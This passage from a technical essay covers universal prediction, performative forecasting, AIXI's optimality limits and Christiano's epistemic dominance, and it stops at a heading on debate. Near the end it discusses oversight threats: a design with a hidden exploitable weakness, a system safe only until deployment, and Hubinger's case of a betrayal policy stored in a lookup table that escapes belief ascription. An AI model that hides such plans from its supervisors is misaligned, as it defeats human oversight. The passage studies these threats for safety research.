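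Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis has an account and bids the reward it promises, up to the amount in its account. The highest bidder chooses, pays its bid and receives the reward. A hypothesis that promises too much loses money and can no longer win. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance, so even one with a bad record gets more chances.

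The paper's example allowance gives hypothesis i 1/(n × i²) units in round n. Over a million rounds, the hypotheses together receive about 24 units, so the agent's estimates are too high by at most about 0.00002 a round on average. But if the first hypothesis always promises and delivers 0.5, the tenth can't outbid it until about round 3 × 10²¹. An allowance of 1/(√n × i²) also satisfies the conditions and cuts the wait to about 660 rounds, but the estimates could then be too high by about 0.003 a round on average over the first million rounds.

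The agent needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it has to match. If they all run within some limit that grows with the number of rounds, the agent can run within the same limit multiplied by a factor that grows as slowly as we like. Except in trivial cases, it needs this factor. This resembles the earlier result for universal learners with independent examples, and it has the same drawback that the agent can try only a few hypotheses at first. Unlike in that result, the rewards here can depend on the agent's choices.

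Oesterheld and colleagues explain why a theory of decisions can't simply be to choose the option with the highest expected reward according to a logical inductor's prices. The agent would need probabilities for what would happen if it chose an option that it will not choose, and the market gets no feedback on such claims. The agent could solve this by sometimes choosing at random, but they don't think rationality should require it.

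Oesterheld and colleagues' criterion allows very different outcomes when two agents that meet it play a game against each other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. They prove that two agents that meet the criterion can learn to cooperate nearly all the time. Other pairs can reach almost any other pattern of play that gives each player more than it could guarantee for itself.

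## Predicting institutions and agents that respond

A forecast can change the event it describes. If a traffic service predicts that a road will be quiet, drivers switch to it and it fills up. If a video site predicts that a visitor will like a video and displays it prominently, the visitor is more likely to watch it. Publishing a forecast about an election, market or legislature can likewise make the forecast less or more likely to come true, so a universal agent that publishes its answers will affect some of the outcomes it has to predict.

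### Forecasts that come true after publication

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that this effect makes economic forecasting impossible, because any forecast with enough authority would change the economy. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes two replies from 1954, one by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani and the other by Herbert Simon. Both replies addressed whether a public forecast, which can affect events in a way a private one does not, could allow for its own effect and still be right.

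Suppose a pollster publishes a forecast p of a candidate's share of the vote, and the candidate then receives a share R(p). The forecast is right if R(p) = p. Shares lie between 0 and 1, so the difference R(p) − p is at least zero when p is 0 and at most zero when p is 1. If R is continuous, the difference can't jump over zero, so it equals zero for some p. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this result to forecasts of many quantities at once, and also gives a fixed point for the prices of a logical inductor.

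For example, suppose some voters favour the underdog, so that a forecast of p produces a vote share of R(p) = 0.7 − 0.4p. A forecast of 0.7 produces a share of 0.42, and a forecast of 0.42 produces about 0.53. Only a forecast of 0.5 comes true.

Copying a specialist can therefore fail even if she is right. Suppose the candidate would receive 0.6 of the vote if nobody published a forecast, and a political scientist privately predicts 0.6. If the universal agent publishes her prediction, the candidate receives 0.46. To publish a correct forecast, the agent also needs to know how voters respond to it.

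The argument doesn't cover responses that jump, just as jumps in traders' orders can leave a market without a fixed point. If a committee passes a bill exactly when the published probability of passing is below 0.5, no forecast is right. The same happens if voters do the opposite of what the forecaster predicts. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) reports that some critics consider continuous responses unrealistic and conclude that the theorem rarely applies. The objection seems stronger for decisions than for vote shares. Thousands of voters may respond gradually, but the winner changes abruptly when the vote share crosses one half. In the underdog example, the correct forecast is exactly one half, so even a pollster who publishes it can't say who will win.

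More than one forecast can also be correct. *Economic Networks* (2022) notes that Brouwer's theorem guarantees a fixed point but not that it is unique or stable. Suppose legislators like to join the winning side, so that if the agent forecasts that a share p of them will support a bill, a share 3p² − 2p³ will actually support it. Forecasts of 0, 0.5 and 1 would all come true. One specialist might predict that nobody will support the bill and another that everybody will, and whichever of these forecasts the agent publishes will be right. Accuracy gives the agent no reason to prefer either, although its choice determines whether the bill passes.

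### Good scores through influence

Machine learning researchers call this effect performativity. In the framework that Perdomo and colleagues proposed in 2020, the distribution of the data depends on which predictive model is in use. A model is performatively stable if, once it is released, no other model would have a lower loss on the resulting data. It is performatively optimal if no other model, released in its place, would have a lower loss on the data resulting from that release.

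A common way to look for a stable model is to retrain on the latest data and release the result. If the underdog pollster publishes 0.7 and then uses each result as the forecast for the next similar election, the forecasts are 0.7, 0.42, 0.532, 0.487 and 0.505. Each step leaves 40 per cent of the error, because the outcome changes by 40 per cent of any change in the forecast. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges whenever the response is weak enough compared with the curvature of the loss. If the outcome is instead 1 − p when the forecast is p, retraining from 0.7 alternates between 0.7 and 0.3 for ever, even though a forecast of 0.5 would be correct.

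Stable and optimal forecasts can differ, and scores on the observed data don't show the difference. Suppose forecasts about a series of bills are partly self-fulfilling, so a bill passes with probability 0.2 + 0.6p when the published forecast is p. The table compares two forecasters, each of whom publishes a fixed forecast for every bill.

| Published forecast | Share of bills that pass | Log loss per bill (bits) | Fixed forecast that fits these outcomes best |
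|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 68% | 0.96 | 0.68 |

The forecast of 0.5 is stable. A forecaster who publishes it for 10,000 bills has, on average, no regret against any fixed forecast, measured on the outcomes that occurred. On those outcomes, a specialist who always said 0.8 would have lost 1.32 bits per bill, so a mixture would soon give her almost no weight. But if the forecaster had published 0.8 throughout, the outcomes would have been different, and the forecaster's total loss would have been about 381 bits lower.

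Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways of getting a low loss. Learning improves the forecasts for the data as they are, and steering changes the data to make them easier to predict. The forecaster who publishes 0.8 lowers their loss by steering, but the forecast is wrong because only 68 per cent of the bills pass. An agent meant to match justified conclusions should not get credit for steering. Stability seems a better standard, although a stable forecast can also influence what happens, as in the example of the legislators who follow the majority.

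Performative regret accounts for the forecaster's influence on outcomes. It compares the forecaster's losses with those the best fixed model would have had if people had used that model instead. The usual difficulty is that the forecaster sees only the outcomes that followed the forecast it published.

Jagadeesan and colleagues showed in 2022 that a known limit on how strongly outcomes respond to forecasts can reduce the number of experiments a forecaster needs. Suppose the forecaster has published 0.5 and knows only that changing the forecast changes a bill's chance of passing by at most 0.6 times as much. If it published 0.99, at most 79.4 per cent of bills would pass and it would lose at least 1.38 bits per bill, so it can reject that forecast without trying it. If it published 0.8, it might lose anything from 0.96 to 1.68 bits per bill, and it can't find out how much without an experiment.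 For a forecast about a war or an existential catastrophe, such an experiment could be unacceptable.

### Predictors that predict each other

A government may respond to a forecast by predicting what the forecaster will say next. The forecaster then has to predict the government's predictions, so each needs hypotheses about the other. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied agents who play a game repeatedly and update their beliefs by Bayes's rule. If each agent initially gives a positive probability to the strategy the other really uses, their play approaches a Nash equilibrium, so that neither could gain much by changing strategy alone. Game theorists say that such initial beliefs contain a grain of truth.

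Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, both players receive 0.75 if both cooperate and 0.25 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 1 and the other receives nothing. Each player believes that the other will cooperate until some round, which may never come, and then defect forever, or will start defecting earlier if the first player defects. The best reply to any such belief is a strategy of the same kind, so each player's beliefs contain a grain of truth. The two players end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever.

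This only works because the list of strategies is so limited. If we add "tit for tat", which copies the opponent's previous move, the best reply may no longer be on the list. Each player could then be using a strategy that isn't on the other's list. Making the list longer does not solve the problem in general, because a Bayesian agent usually needs more computing power than any of the strategies it considers. Two equally powerful agents therefore can't include each other's strategies in their lists, for much the same reason that no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence.

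Reflective oracles, which answer questions about programs that use the same oracle, remove this obstacle in the ideal case. Leike considers all environments that a program with a fixed reflective oracle can simulate, and proves that a best strategy for a Bayesian mixture of them needs only the same oracle. To choose between actions A and B, the agent refers to a program that outputs 1 with probability

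(expected reward of A − expected reward of B + 1) ÷ 2,

with rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It asks the oracle whether this probability is greater than 1/2, and takes A if the answer is "yes" and B if it is "no". If the actions are equally good, the oracle may answer at random, and either choice is optimal. Since a program with the oracle can carry out this strategy, other agents of the same kind can include it among their hypotheses.

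Even with a grain of truth, an agent may have to remain very uncertain. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. If either player chose heads more than half the time, the other could exploit it. At the only equilibrium, both choose heads or tails with equal probability, so each correctly gives the other choosing heads a probability of 0.5 and wins half the time.

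Leike's agents treat their own strategy as separate from the world they predict. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) propose agents that also predict their own actions. Each hypothesis describes a whole universe, including the agent and any others in it. The researchers use reflective oracles to construct a class of hypotheses that includes every computable universe and, they claim, always contains a grain of truth. They also claim that such agents can predict each other consistently, without an endless regress of "I predict that you predict that I predict".

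An agent can therefore treat its own choice as evidence about what a similar agent will do. Suppose an agent playing Leike's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma believes that, whichever action it takes, the other player will make the same choice with probability q. It then expects a payoff of 0.75q if it cooperates and 0.25q + (1 − q) if it defects, so it will cooperate when q is greater than 2/3. An agent that considered only what its choice causes would defect, because defecting gains it 0.25 whatever the other player does. Two identical copies that reason in the first way each receive 0.75 a round, compared with 0.25 each for two that reason in the second way.

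Meulemans and colleagues state that their agents converge to a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's strategy is nearly the best according to its own beliefs. This result is weaker than it may seem, because an agent that always defects gets no evidence about how the other player would respond to cooperation, and could hold a mistaken belief about this indefinitely. Like Leike's agents, these agents rely on an oracle that no program can replace.

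### Two devices that cannot both succeed

David Wolpert proved in 2008 that two predictors sometimes can't both predict each other, however much computing power they have. He defined an inference device as anything that can be set up in different ways and then answers "yes" or "no". A device can infer a quantity if, for each yes-or-no question about that quantity, at least one set-up guarantees the correct answer. Wolpert showed that if we can choose the set-ups of two devices independently, the devices can't both infer each other's answers.

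The proof is by contradiction. Suppose devices A and B can each infer the other's answer. Then some set-up of A makes it correctly answer "Is B's answer yes?", so A's answer always matches B's. Some set-up of B also makes it correctly answer "Is A's answer no?", so B's answer is always the opposite of A's. If we choose both set-ups at once, the two answers must be both the same and different, which is impossible.

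Wolpert's theorem is consistent with the results about reflective oracles, because it requires answers given with certainty, while Leike's agents give probabilities. The theorem also allows one device to infer another, as long as the second can't infer the first. A universal agent might therefore predict every answer of a specialist that can't predict all of the agent's answers. But it can't do this for an institution that also predicts the agent's answers with certainty and can choose its questions independently.

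### A learner that acts

An agent that acts can affect both what happens and which evidence it sees. The standard ideal of such an agent is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. In each round, AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. It applies Solomonoff's method to environments and chooses the action with the highest expected total of future rewards, usually counting later rewards for less. Its choices are even harder to compute than Solomonoff's predictions. Leike proved that they are not limit computable in general, because no sequence of improving guesses can always detect an exact tie between two actions. A limit computable method can find actions that are almost as good.

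Good predictions are not enough for AIXI to act well. Its estimate of the reward its own strategy will earn converges to the correct value if the true environment is in the mixture. But it may never learn what would have happened if it had acted differently.

Some mistakes are also permanent. Suppose an agent has to choose between two doors. One leads to a reward of 1 in every later round and the other to a reward of 0, and the agent can't go back. In one world the good door is on the left, and in another it is on the right. An agent that picks the left door has no regret in the first world and a regret of 1,000 after 1,000 rounds in the second. An agent that flips a coin has an expected regret of 500 in both worlds after the same number of rounds.

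A specialist who knows which door is good loses nothing. The universal agent can find out only by going through a door, when it is too late to use the knowledge. In the prediction problems, a mixture that starts with two equally weighted experts loses at most one bit more than the better expert, but no such guarantee is possible for an agent that can fall into a trap.

### Which standards of optimality survive

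Leike examines several definitions of an optimal agent for environments that may be any computable process. The table summarises the results.

| Standard | What the agent must do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible behaviour | Earn as much as an agent that knows the true environment | Impossible in every environment at once |
| Pareto optimality | Have no rival that does at least as well everywhere and better somewhere | Every agent meets it |
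| Bayes optimality | Earn the highest average reward, weighted by a prior | Depends on the choice of prior |
| Asymptotic optimality | Eventually act almost as well as possible from its current position | Achievable, but not by AIXI |
| Sublinear regret | Have a regret per round that shrinks to zero | Impossible if there are traps |

Pareto optimality is useless here because every agent is Pareto optimal. If a rival does better than an agent in some environment, the two must respond differently to some history. We can construct an environment that reproduces this history, then gives a reward of 1 for ever if the next action is the one the agent is more likely to take than its rival, and 0 for ever otherwise. The agent does better than its rival there, so the rival isn't at least as good in every environment.

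Bayes optimality depends on the prior much more than Solomonoff's predictions do. Leike constructs a "dogmatic prior" that makes AIXI follow almost any fixed strategy. The prior pairs each environment with a copy that behaves identically while the agent follows the strategy, but gives no more rewards once the agent disobeys. The copy gets 99 per cent of the original environment's weight. An obedient agent never sees evidence against the copies, because they differ from the originals only after disobedience. The agent therefore expects at most 0.01 in future reward from disobeying, on a scale from 0 to 1, and obeys as long as it expects more than that from following the strategy.

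For example, suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 whenever it predicts the next bit of a sequence correctly. A suitable dogmatic prior could permanently prevent AIXI from exploring and keep it on a strategy that is right only a third of the time, while random guessing would be right half the time. Yet this prior still gives each environment at least 1 per cent of its original weight, so it would do little harm if used only to predict the agent's observations. The total log loss would be at most about 6.6 bits higher than with the original prior.

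AIXI can explore too little even without a dogmatic prior. Laurent Orseau proved this with an environment in which a safe action gives a reward of 0.5, while exploring means going several rounds without reward. After enough failures, the agent judges the safe action good enough and stops exploring. If exploring later starts to yield a reward of 1, the agent never detects the change and receives half the reward it could from then on.

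Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, explores more. The agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best strategy for that environment for a while, and then picks again. Leike proved that the expected difference between the agent's prospects and the best available ones tends to zero in every environment in the class. The result extends to several agents that share a reflective oracle. If they all use Thompson sampling, they approach a Nash equilibrium in any computable game, even if they don't know the rules at first.

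This exploration can greatly reduce an agent's reward. Suppose an agent has 101 levers and knows that one always gives a reward of 0.99. One of the others gives 1, but the agent doesn't know which, and the rest give nothing. Over 100 rounds, a Bayesian agent pulls the known lever and gets about 1 unit less than the maximum. An agent that uses Thompson sampling tries about 50 levers on average before it finds the best one, so it gets about 50 units less than the maximum.

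An agent can also fall into a trap and still count as asymptotically optimal. After it has gone through the bad door, no action earns any reward, so whatever it does is optimal from there. An asymptotically optimal agent even has to try actions that look like traps, because one of them might lead to a large reward. Leike concludes that in environments with traps, an agent either falls into one or fails to be asymptotically optimal.

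The situation is better if the environment is recoverable, meaning that the lasting loss from earlier mistakes shrinks to zero once the agent switches to the best strategy. Asymptotic optimality then implies that regret per round shrinks to zero, under some conditions on how the agent weighs later rewards. Many political decisions may be recoverable in roughly this sense, since a parliament can repeal a bad law. An existential catastrophe is by definition not recoverable. To avoid one, a universal agent that doesn't already know which door is safe has to rely on a specialist who does, before any result can show that the specialist is right.

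## Trust as the standard for better-informed beliefs

Anyone who relies on a specialist before the results are known needs a reason that doesn't depend on them. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Paul Christiano (2019) proposed a test for this based on trust. The test is whose answer an observer would adopt after learning what the universal agent and the specialist each believe. The observer can apply it even to a question that comes up only once or is never settled.

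### Why nobody can be more accurate about everything

Learning an extra true fact can make an estimate worse, as it did for the forecaster who knew about the falling air pressure. Defining "better informed" as having more accurate beliefs about every quantity is therefore too strict.

Suppose exactly one of three safety methods works, and each seems equally likely to be the one. A test that rules out one of the two bad methods raises the other bad method's probability from 1/3 to 1/2. Whenever a true fact rules out some possibilities but leaves a false one open, Bayes's rule redistributes the excluded probability among all the remaining possibilities, so the false one becomes more probable.

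Christiano also considered comparing what the two agents know, but he had no definition of knowledge or justified belief. He therefore compares their beliefs from an observer's point of view.

### Epistemic dominance

Write 𝔼[X] for the observer's estimate of a quantity X, 𝔼¹[X] for the universal agent's estimate and 𝔼²[X] for the specialist's. The raised numbers are labels, not powers. If X is 1 when a statement is true and 0 when it is false, the estimates are probabilities. The agent epistemically dominates the specialist, from the observer's point of view, if

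𝔼[X | Φ] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ]

for every bounded quantity X and every suitable fact Φ about the beliefs of the agent and the specialist. The left side is the observer's estimate of X after learning Φ. The right side is what the observer, after learning Φ, expects the agent's estimate to be. So if the observer learns that the agent gives a statement 0.8 and the specialist gives it 0.3, the observer's own probability has to be 0.8.

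The table shows an observer's beliefs about one yes-or-no question, written as 120 equally likely cases.

| Agent's probability of "yes" | Specialist's probability of "yes" | Cases | Cases where the answer is "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 50 | 40 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 10 | 8 |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 10 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 50 | 10 |

In every row, the share of "yes" answers equals the agent's probability, so the specialist's opinion adds nothing once the observer knows the agent's. The equation also holds if the observer learns less, for example only that the specialist says 0.3. The answer is "yes" in 18 of those 60 cases, or 30 per cent, and the agent's average probability in them is also 0.3.

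Suppose the answer were "yes" in only 6 of the 10 cases in the second row. The observer would settle on 0.6 after hearing 0.8 and 0.3. This would mean the specialist had noticed something the agent missed, so the agent would not dominate the specialist.

Even an agent that agrees with the specialist may fail the test. In *How to serve two epistemic masters*, Schwarz describes two investigators who have seen different evidence about a crime and both give a probability of 0.8 that Jones did it. If the two bodies of evidence are independent, an observer who began at 0.5 and learns both probabilities should end up at about 0.94. An agent that had seen only the first investigator's evidence would give 0.8, so it would not dominate the second investigator.

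Unlike low regret, dominance also requires an agent to combine what different specialists know. In the earlier example, a neural network researcher knows which of two safety methods works, and a political scientist knows which one a new law will require. If the observer trusts each specialist on their own subject, an agent that dominates both specialists has to know which method works and which one the law will require. An observer who learned both beliefs from the agent could work out whether the law will require the method that fails. By the equation, the agent has to give the same answer.

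The agent does not have to match a lucky guess, even on a single question. The theorem about a rival's code could not distinguish a program that had computed the length of the shortest Swedish round trip from one that had guessed it, but an observer who knows how each program works will trust only the first. Christiano therefore treats dominance as a property of how we describe a computation, and not only of its output. The programs that print answers to P versus NP give the observer no reason to change its mind, so the agent does not have to match them either.

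Christiano restricts Φ to facts that are simple to define and that someone could confirm by checking finitely many estimates to limited precision. This allows "the agent's estimate is between 0.79 and 0.81" but excludes "the agent's estimate is exactly 0.8". He added the restriction partly to avoid paradoxes, though he says questions about the agent's own behaviour are still tricky. For example, if a statement is true exactly when the agent gives it a probability below 0.5, an observer who learns which side of 0.5 the agent's estimate is on also learns whether the statement is true, and so can't adopt that estimate. The definition would have to exclude such statements or blur the threshold, as Garrabrant and colleagues did for a reasoner's trust in its own later prices.

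### Reading beliefs off a computation

Christiano finds out what the universal agent believes by asking it. This would not work for the specialists, because a specialist may be a computation that doesn't answer questions or answers them dishonestly. For specialists, he uses ascription, meaning any reasonable procedure for attributing beliefs to a computation.

One way to infer a computation's beliefs is to assume that it is pursuing a goal and work out which beliefs would make its choices sensible. Suppose a chess program avoids a certain line of play. If it is trying to win, it presumably believes that its opponent would win that line. From many such moves we might infer general beliefs, such as how many extra turns a pawn is worth. If we instead assumed that the program was trying to play like a human, its moves would imply beliefs about what humans do.

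Another procedure is to check how a program's output depends on the facts. Suppose a program outputs 1 for prime numbers and 0 for all others. It outputs 1 for 113,327 and would have output 0 if that number had been composite, so we can say it knows the number is prime. However, 113,327 could not have been composite, and Christiano isn't sure anyone can make precise sense of what the program would have done if it had been.

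We can also attribute beliefs to part of a computation, or to its behaviour under certain conditions. For example, a component that arranges data in memory can have beliefs about how the rest of the program will use the data. A system that answers the same question differently in English and Spanish gets a separate set of beliefs for each language.

Christiano requires the universal agent to dominate the beliefs that any reasonable procedure attributes to a computation, without deciding which of these beliefs the computation "really" has. Silly attributions are easy to match. If someone claims that an adding machine has religious beliefs, the observer will not adopt those beliefs, so the agent can ignore them.

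A procedure counts as unreasonable if it does the hard work itself. For example, a procedure might credit a pocket calculator with knowing the factors of every 1,000-digit number, but find those factors by running an enormous search of its own. The factors would be correct, but the calculator would not have helped find them. Christiano has no exact rule for separating the work of the procedure from the work of the computation, and he calls this the biggest source of informality in the definition.

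It is particularly hard to decide what counts as a belief of a program that simulates a room atom by atom. If Alice and Bob are in the room, the simulation determines what they will do next, but nothing in it explicitly represents people. If we count beliefs about Alice and Bob as beliefs of the program, the universal agent has to work out which atoms make up which person and report the result in ordinary language. Christiano hopes that this is not much harder than finding the simulation, since a simulation that can be used to answer questions about people must already have some connection to them.

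Christiano's most difficult example is a program that forecasts the stock market by filling in a large table of numbers under certain constraints and reading off one entry. The forecasts are good, and the other, unlabelled entries may contain accurate information about the world. The universal agent has to find an interpretation of the table that explains both why the constraints hold and why the forecasts succeed. He thinks a sophisticated Bayesian reasoner could probably do this, but he describes the argument as speculative.

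He is more optimistic about programs that design other programs. If program f designs program g and has good reasons to expect g to work, an agent that dominates f also has those reasons. It can then approach g knowing everything that f knew.

### An agent that grows with its rival

No fixed agent can dominate computations of every size, so Christiano uses a family of agents in which each computation C has its own agent, A[C], that has to match it. The family is ascription universal if, for every C, the beliefs that A[C] reports dominate the beliefs that any reasonable procedure attributes to C.

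In the idealised version, A[C] depends only on how complex C is, so the same agent has to match all computations of that complexity. In the practical version, A[C] can also use C itself as a hint. For example, if C trains a neural network, A[C] might be able to inspect the network's internal values throughout training.

The agent is meant to be only slightly more powerful than the computation it matches. Christiano hopes to find a reasoning procedure that, with k times the computing budget, dominates the same procedure with the original budget, for some constant k. A mixture of experts could not meet this standard, because it must run every expert. Whether debate or delegated reasoning could meet it is separate from whether the definition is good.

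### Experts who doubt themselves

Philosophers call this kind of trust deference. Under the standard principle, Reflection, you adopt an expert's probabilities when you learn them. *How to serve two epistemic masters* (Wroński and Gyenis, 2024) describes a version close to dominance, which Haim Gaifman proposed in the 1980s. Someone who trusts an expert in Gaifman's sense still adopts the expert's probability for a statement after learning any finite number of facts about the expert's other probabilities. Dominance extends this to facts about a rival's beliefs.

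Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, argue that Reflection is too strict because it rules out deference to modest experts, who are not certain that their own opinions are the ones to follow. Suppose you want to follow the best judge in some field, and Ann is only 80 per cent sure that she is the best judge. If you suppose that she is, you are certain of it, but copying her probabilities would make you only 80 per cent sure.

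A popular alternative is to adopt the opinions the expert would have after learning that they are the expert. Dorst and colleagues show that this standard is too weak, because it allows you to defer to someone who gives the truth a probability of 0.2 whichever way things turn out, and who would therefore lose every even-money bet.

One proposal is that you defer to an expert if you would let the expert make any decision for you, using the expert's probabilities and your preferences. Suppose you think a bill is equally likely to pass or fail, and you know the expert gives it a probability of 0.9 if it will pass and 0.2 if it will fail. When you hear 0.9, you should become certain that the bill will pass, rather than adopt 0.9 yourself. But you would still let the expert bet for you, because the expert always considers the true outcome more likely.

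Dorst and colleagues prove that, with finitely many possibilities, this willingness to let the expert decide is equivalent to a principle they call total trust. For every quantity X and every number t, it requires

your estimate of X, given that the expert's estimate is at least t, to be at least t.

The principle also implies that if you learn the expert's estimate is at most t, yours should be at most t. Total trust in someone's estimate of a quantity is equivalent to expecting that estimate to be more accurate than your own, under every measure of accuracy in a large class. Because the guarantee concerns expected accuracy, it doesn't require the expert to be closer to the truth in every case, which would be impossible.

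By this standard, dominance is stricter than it needs to be. If the expert in the example were a universal agent, the observer would become certain on seeing its estimate of 0.9, so the equation would fail. The agent would not dominate even a specialist who knew nothing, although the observer would let it make every decision about the bill. A weaker definition could require only that the observer still totally trusts the agent after learning what the specialist believes. But Φ could not include every fact about the agent's estimates, because an observer who learned that an estimate was both at least 0.9 and at most 0.9 would have to adopt 0.9 exactly, which would restore the original equation.

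### Two forecasters who may disagree

Gallow, in *No One Can Serve Two Epistemic Masters*, proves a limit on deferring to two experts who sometimes disagree, such as the weather forecasters Al and Bert. No one whose beliefs obey the laws of probability can adopt Al's probability after hearing only Al's forecast, adopt Bert's after hearing only his, and take a weighted average after hearing both, although doing all three seems reasonable.

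Let A and B be the two forecasts, and let w be the weight on Al's, which is more than 0 and less than 1. The proof has three steps:

1. Suppose you hear only that Al's forecast is a. Your probability is then w × a + (1 − w) × (the forecast you expect from Bert). Trust in Al requires this to equal a, so you must expect a from Bert too. In the same way, if you hear only Bert's forecast, you must expect the same from Al.
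2. It follows that the average value of A × B equals the average value of A², and also the average value of B².
3. The average of (A − B)² is the average of A² minus twice the average of A × B plus the average of B², which is zero. A square can't be negative, so you must be certain that the forecasts agree.

In Gallow's example, a friend remembers that both forecasts were 1/3 but not whether each was for rain or for shine. Each forecaster's probability of rain is therefore either 1/3 or 2/3. Suppose all four combinations are equally likely and you weight the forecasters equally. You then learn that Al's probability of rain is 1/3. Bert's is still equally likely to be 1/3 or 2/3, so the combined probability is equally likely to be 1/3 or 1/2. Your probability of rain is the average of these two values, 5/12, rather than the 1/3 that trust in Al requires.

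Wroński and Gyenis extend the result to every method that puts the combined probability strictly between two differing forecasts, provided that each forecaster has finitely many possible forecasts. They also test multiplying the odds, as in the case of the two investigators, which can give a probability outside this range. If one expert says 0.6 or 0.4 and the other says 0.7 or 0.3, this method lets you trust both. But you can't trust both if Al says 0.7 or 0.8 and Bert says 0.6 or 0.9. When Al says 0.8, the combined probability is 0.86 or 0.97, depending on Bert's forecast, so you can't adopt 0.8 after hearing Al alone.

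Dominance avoids Gallow's result because it gives the specialist no weight once the observer knows the agent's opinion, whereas the proof requires both weights to be above zero. Gallow suggests that one expert's opinion might trump the other's. Schwarz objects that you could then no longer trust the trumped expert's forecast when it was the only one you heard. This is true in the example of the friend, but not in general. In the table of 120 cases, the agent trumps the specialist, but the answer is still "yes" in 42 of the 60 cases where the specialist's forecast is 0.7 and in 18 of the 60 where it is 0.3. An observer who doesn't know the agent's forecast can therefore adopt the specialist's.

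This only works if the agent's forecasts range at least as widely as the specialist's. If the specialist sometimes forecast 0.1 and the agent never forecast below 0.2, an observer who trusted the agent completely could not adopt 0.1. The condition is reasonable because an agent with more information can usually make more extreme forecasts.

However, two agents can't dominate each other. An observer who accepted that each of two universal agents dominated the other would have to adopt both of their answers, and so be certain that they agreed.

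Schwarz recommends a more flexible way to trust two experts. Suppose one is the objective chance of rain tomorrow, which is 0.8, and the other is your own probability of rain once tomorrow comes. If you will look out and see rain, your probability will be 1, and you should prefer it to the chance. If you won't look, it will stay at 0.6, and you should prefer the chance. Neither expert dominates the other, so you can trust both, but a universal agent that had to dominate both would need to know both the chance and what you will see.

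### What the observer knows

An agent can fail the test because the observer knows something that no specialist does. Suppose the observer tosses a coin in private and sees heads. The observer's probability of heads is 1, so the agent's has to be 1 too. Christiano accepts that a system whose answers depend on Alice's judgement can't be universal from his point of view unless he believes that Alice knows everything he knows.

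One commenter on the post suggested a weaker condition. Once the observer has heard the agent's estimate of X, further facts about the agent's and the specialist's beliefs should not change the observer's own estimate of X. The agent can meet this condition without knowing about the coin, but the condition still fails when the observer's private knowledge combines with what the agent knows. Suppose only the observer knows that a new law will require method B, and only the agent knows that A works and B doesn't. Asked whether the law will require a method that works, the agent gives a probability of 0.5. If the observer then learns that the agent believes B doesn't work, the observer becomes certain that the law won't require a working method.

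The observer could give the agent all the relevant information, much as the engineer did when she chose the background information for Solomonoff induction. This is harder if the agent relies on human judges who can read only short messages, because people use some of their knowledge only when they can consider a large amount of material. We would then have to judge the agent from the point of view of someone who lacks that knowledge. Christiano gives the example of learning that an AI system would seem safe to you if you knew little chemistry. He thinks this should be reassuring overall, but the system might still cause a disaster that any chemist would have foreseen. He considers the dependence on an observer a flaw and hopes a better definition will deal with justified belief directly.

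### Trust without truth

Since dominance depends on the observer, two people can disagree about whether an agent meets the standard. A company's engineers might conclude that their system serves users well, while a user with different beliefs concludes that it doesn't. Christiano considers such disagreement normal for any product.

His main defence is that the standard addresses the reasons we have to expect harm. Suppose a computation proposes a computer design with a hidden weakness that an attacker could exploit. If the observer has reason to think the computation knows the weakness will work, a universal agent must know it too, so a supervisor relying on the agent could reject the design. The computation could still succeed by using an assumption that looked foolish but happened to be right, but the observer would have no reason to expect that.

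The defence needs an extension if someone tries many computations. A trick with a one-in-a-million chance of working is a minor concern, but among ten million such tricks, about ten will work, and testing them all reveals which ones. Christiano therefore wants the agent to dominate the whole process, including the selection of the successful tricks.

More seriously, an observer can trust an agent for bad reasons. Someone who was certain that an astrologer was always right would find that the astrologer dominated every astronomer. A system built to give the most convincing answer could also meet the standard for an observer who mistook persuasiveness for accuracy. The definition requires the observer to keep trusting the agent after learning any suitable fact about what the agent and the specialist believe, so the observer can't just ignore the specialist. But those facts may not reveal the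 mistake, and no condition on the observer's probabilities can guarantee that those probabilities match the world.

A good record does not remove the problem, because "this system is right" and "this system is right whenever we can check" predict the same record. The same is true of Ebtekar and colleagues' system that is safe until deployment. Epistemic dominance is therefore a useful standard only for an observer whose initial judgements are reasonable.

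### Beliefs that behaviour does not reveal

Another commenter argued that we can't infer an agent's beliefs from its behaviour without assuming how rational it is. A chess program that gives away its queen may have found a winning attack, may be trying to lose, or may play badly. The commenter claimed to have proved a similar result for preferences, and concluded that our interpretation determines what the program believes.

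Christiano replies that he doesn't assume there is a fact about what a system believes, since the agent has to match every reasonable interpretation. If the program had worked out a winning attack, then it knows the attack under one of these interpretations, so the agent has to know it too. The other interpretations do no harm. This answers the objection as long as the reasonable procedures include the one that finds the hidden knowledge. But nobody can prove that they do without an exact definition of "reasonable".

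Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, has described a case where a system may have no beliefs to find. Suppose a training process searches for ways to betray its supervisor and stores the results in a table that lists an action for each situation. The finished system only looks up actions in the table, without searching or planning, so a reasonable procedure for identifying its beliefs might find none about betrayal. An agent could then dominate the system without knowing that the system is dangerous.

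Hubinger proposes that the agent should have to dominate the entire training process, since the search that filled in the table did have the relevant beliefs. This fits Christiano's proposal for computations that select other computations, but it makes the agent's task much larger. Looking up an entry takes almost no computing power, but the search that produced the table may have taken an enormous amount, so an agent only slightly more powerful than the finished system would be too weak.

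## Using debate and delegated reasoning to match a stronger computation

A person with an hour to think can't repeat a week's work by a powerful computer. The person needs help to dominate the computer's beliefs, meaning that an observer would always adopt the person's answer. Many copies of the person could divide up the reasoning, or two AI systems could argue against each other.

### Delegation and debate

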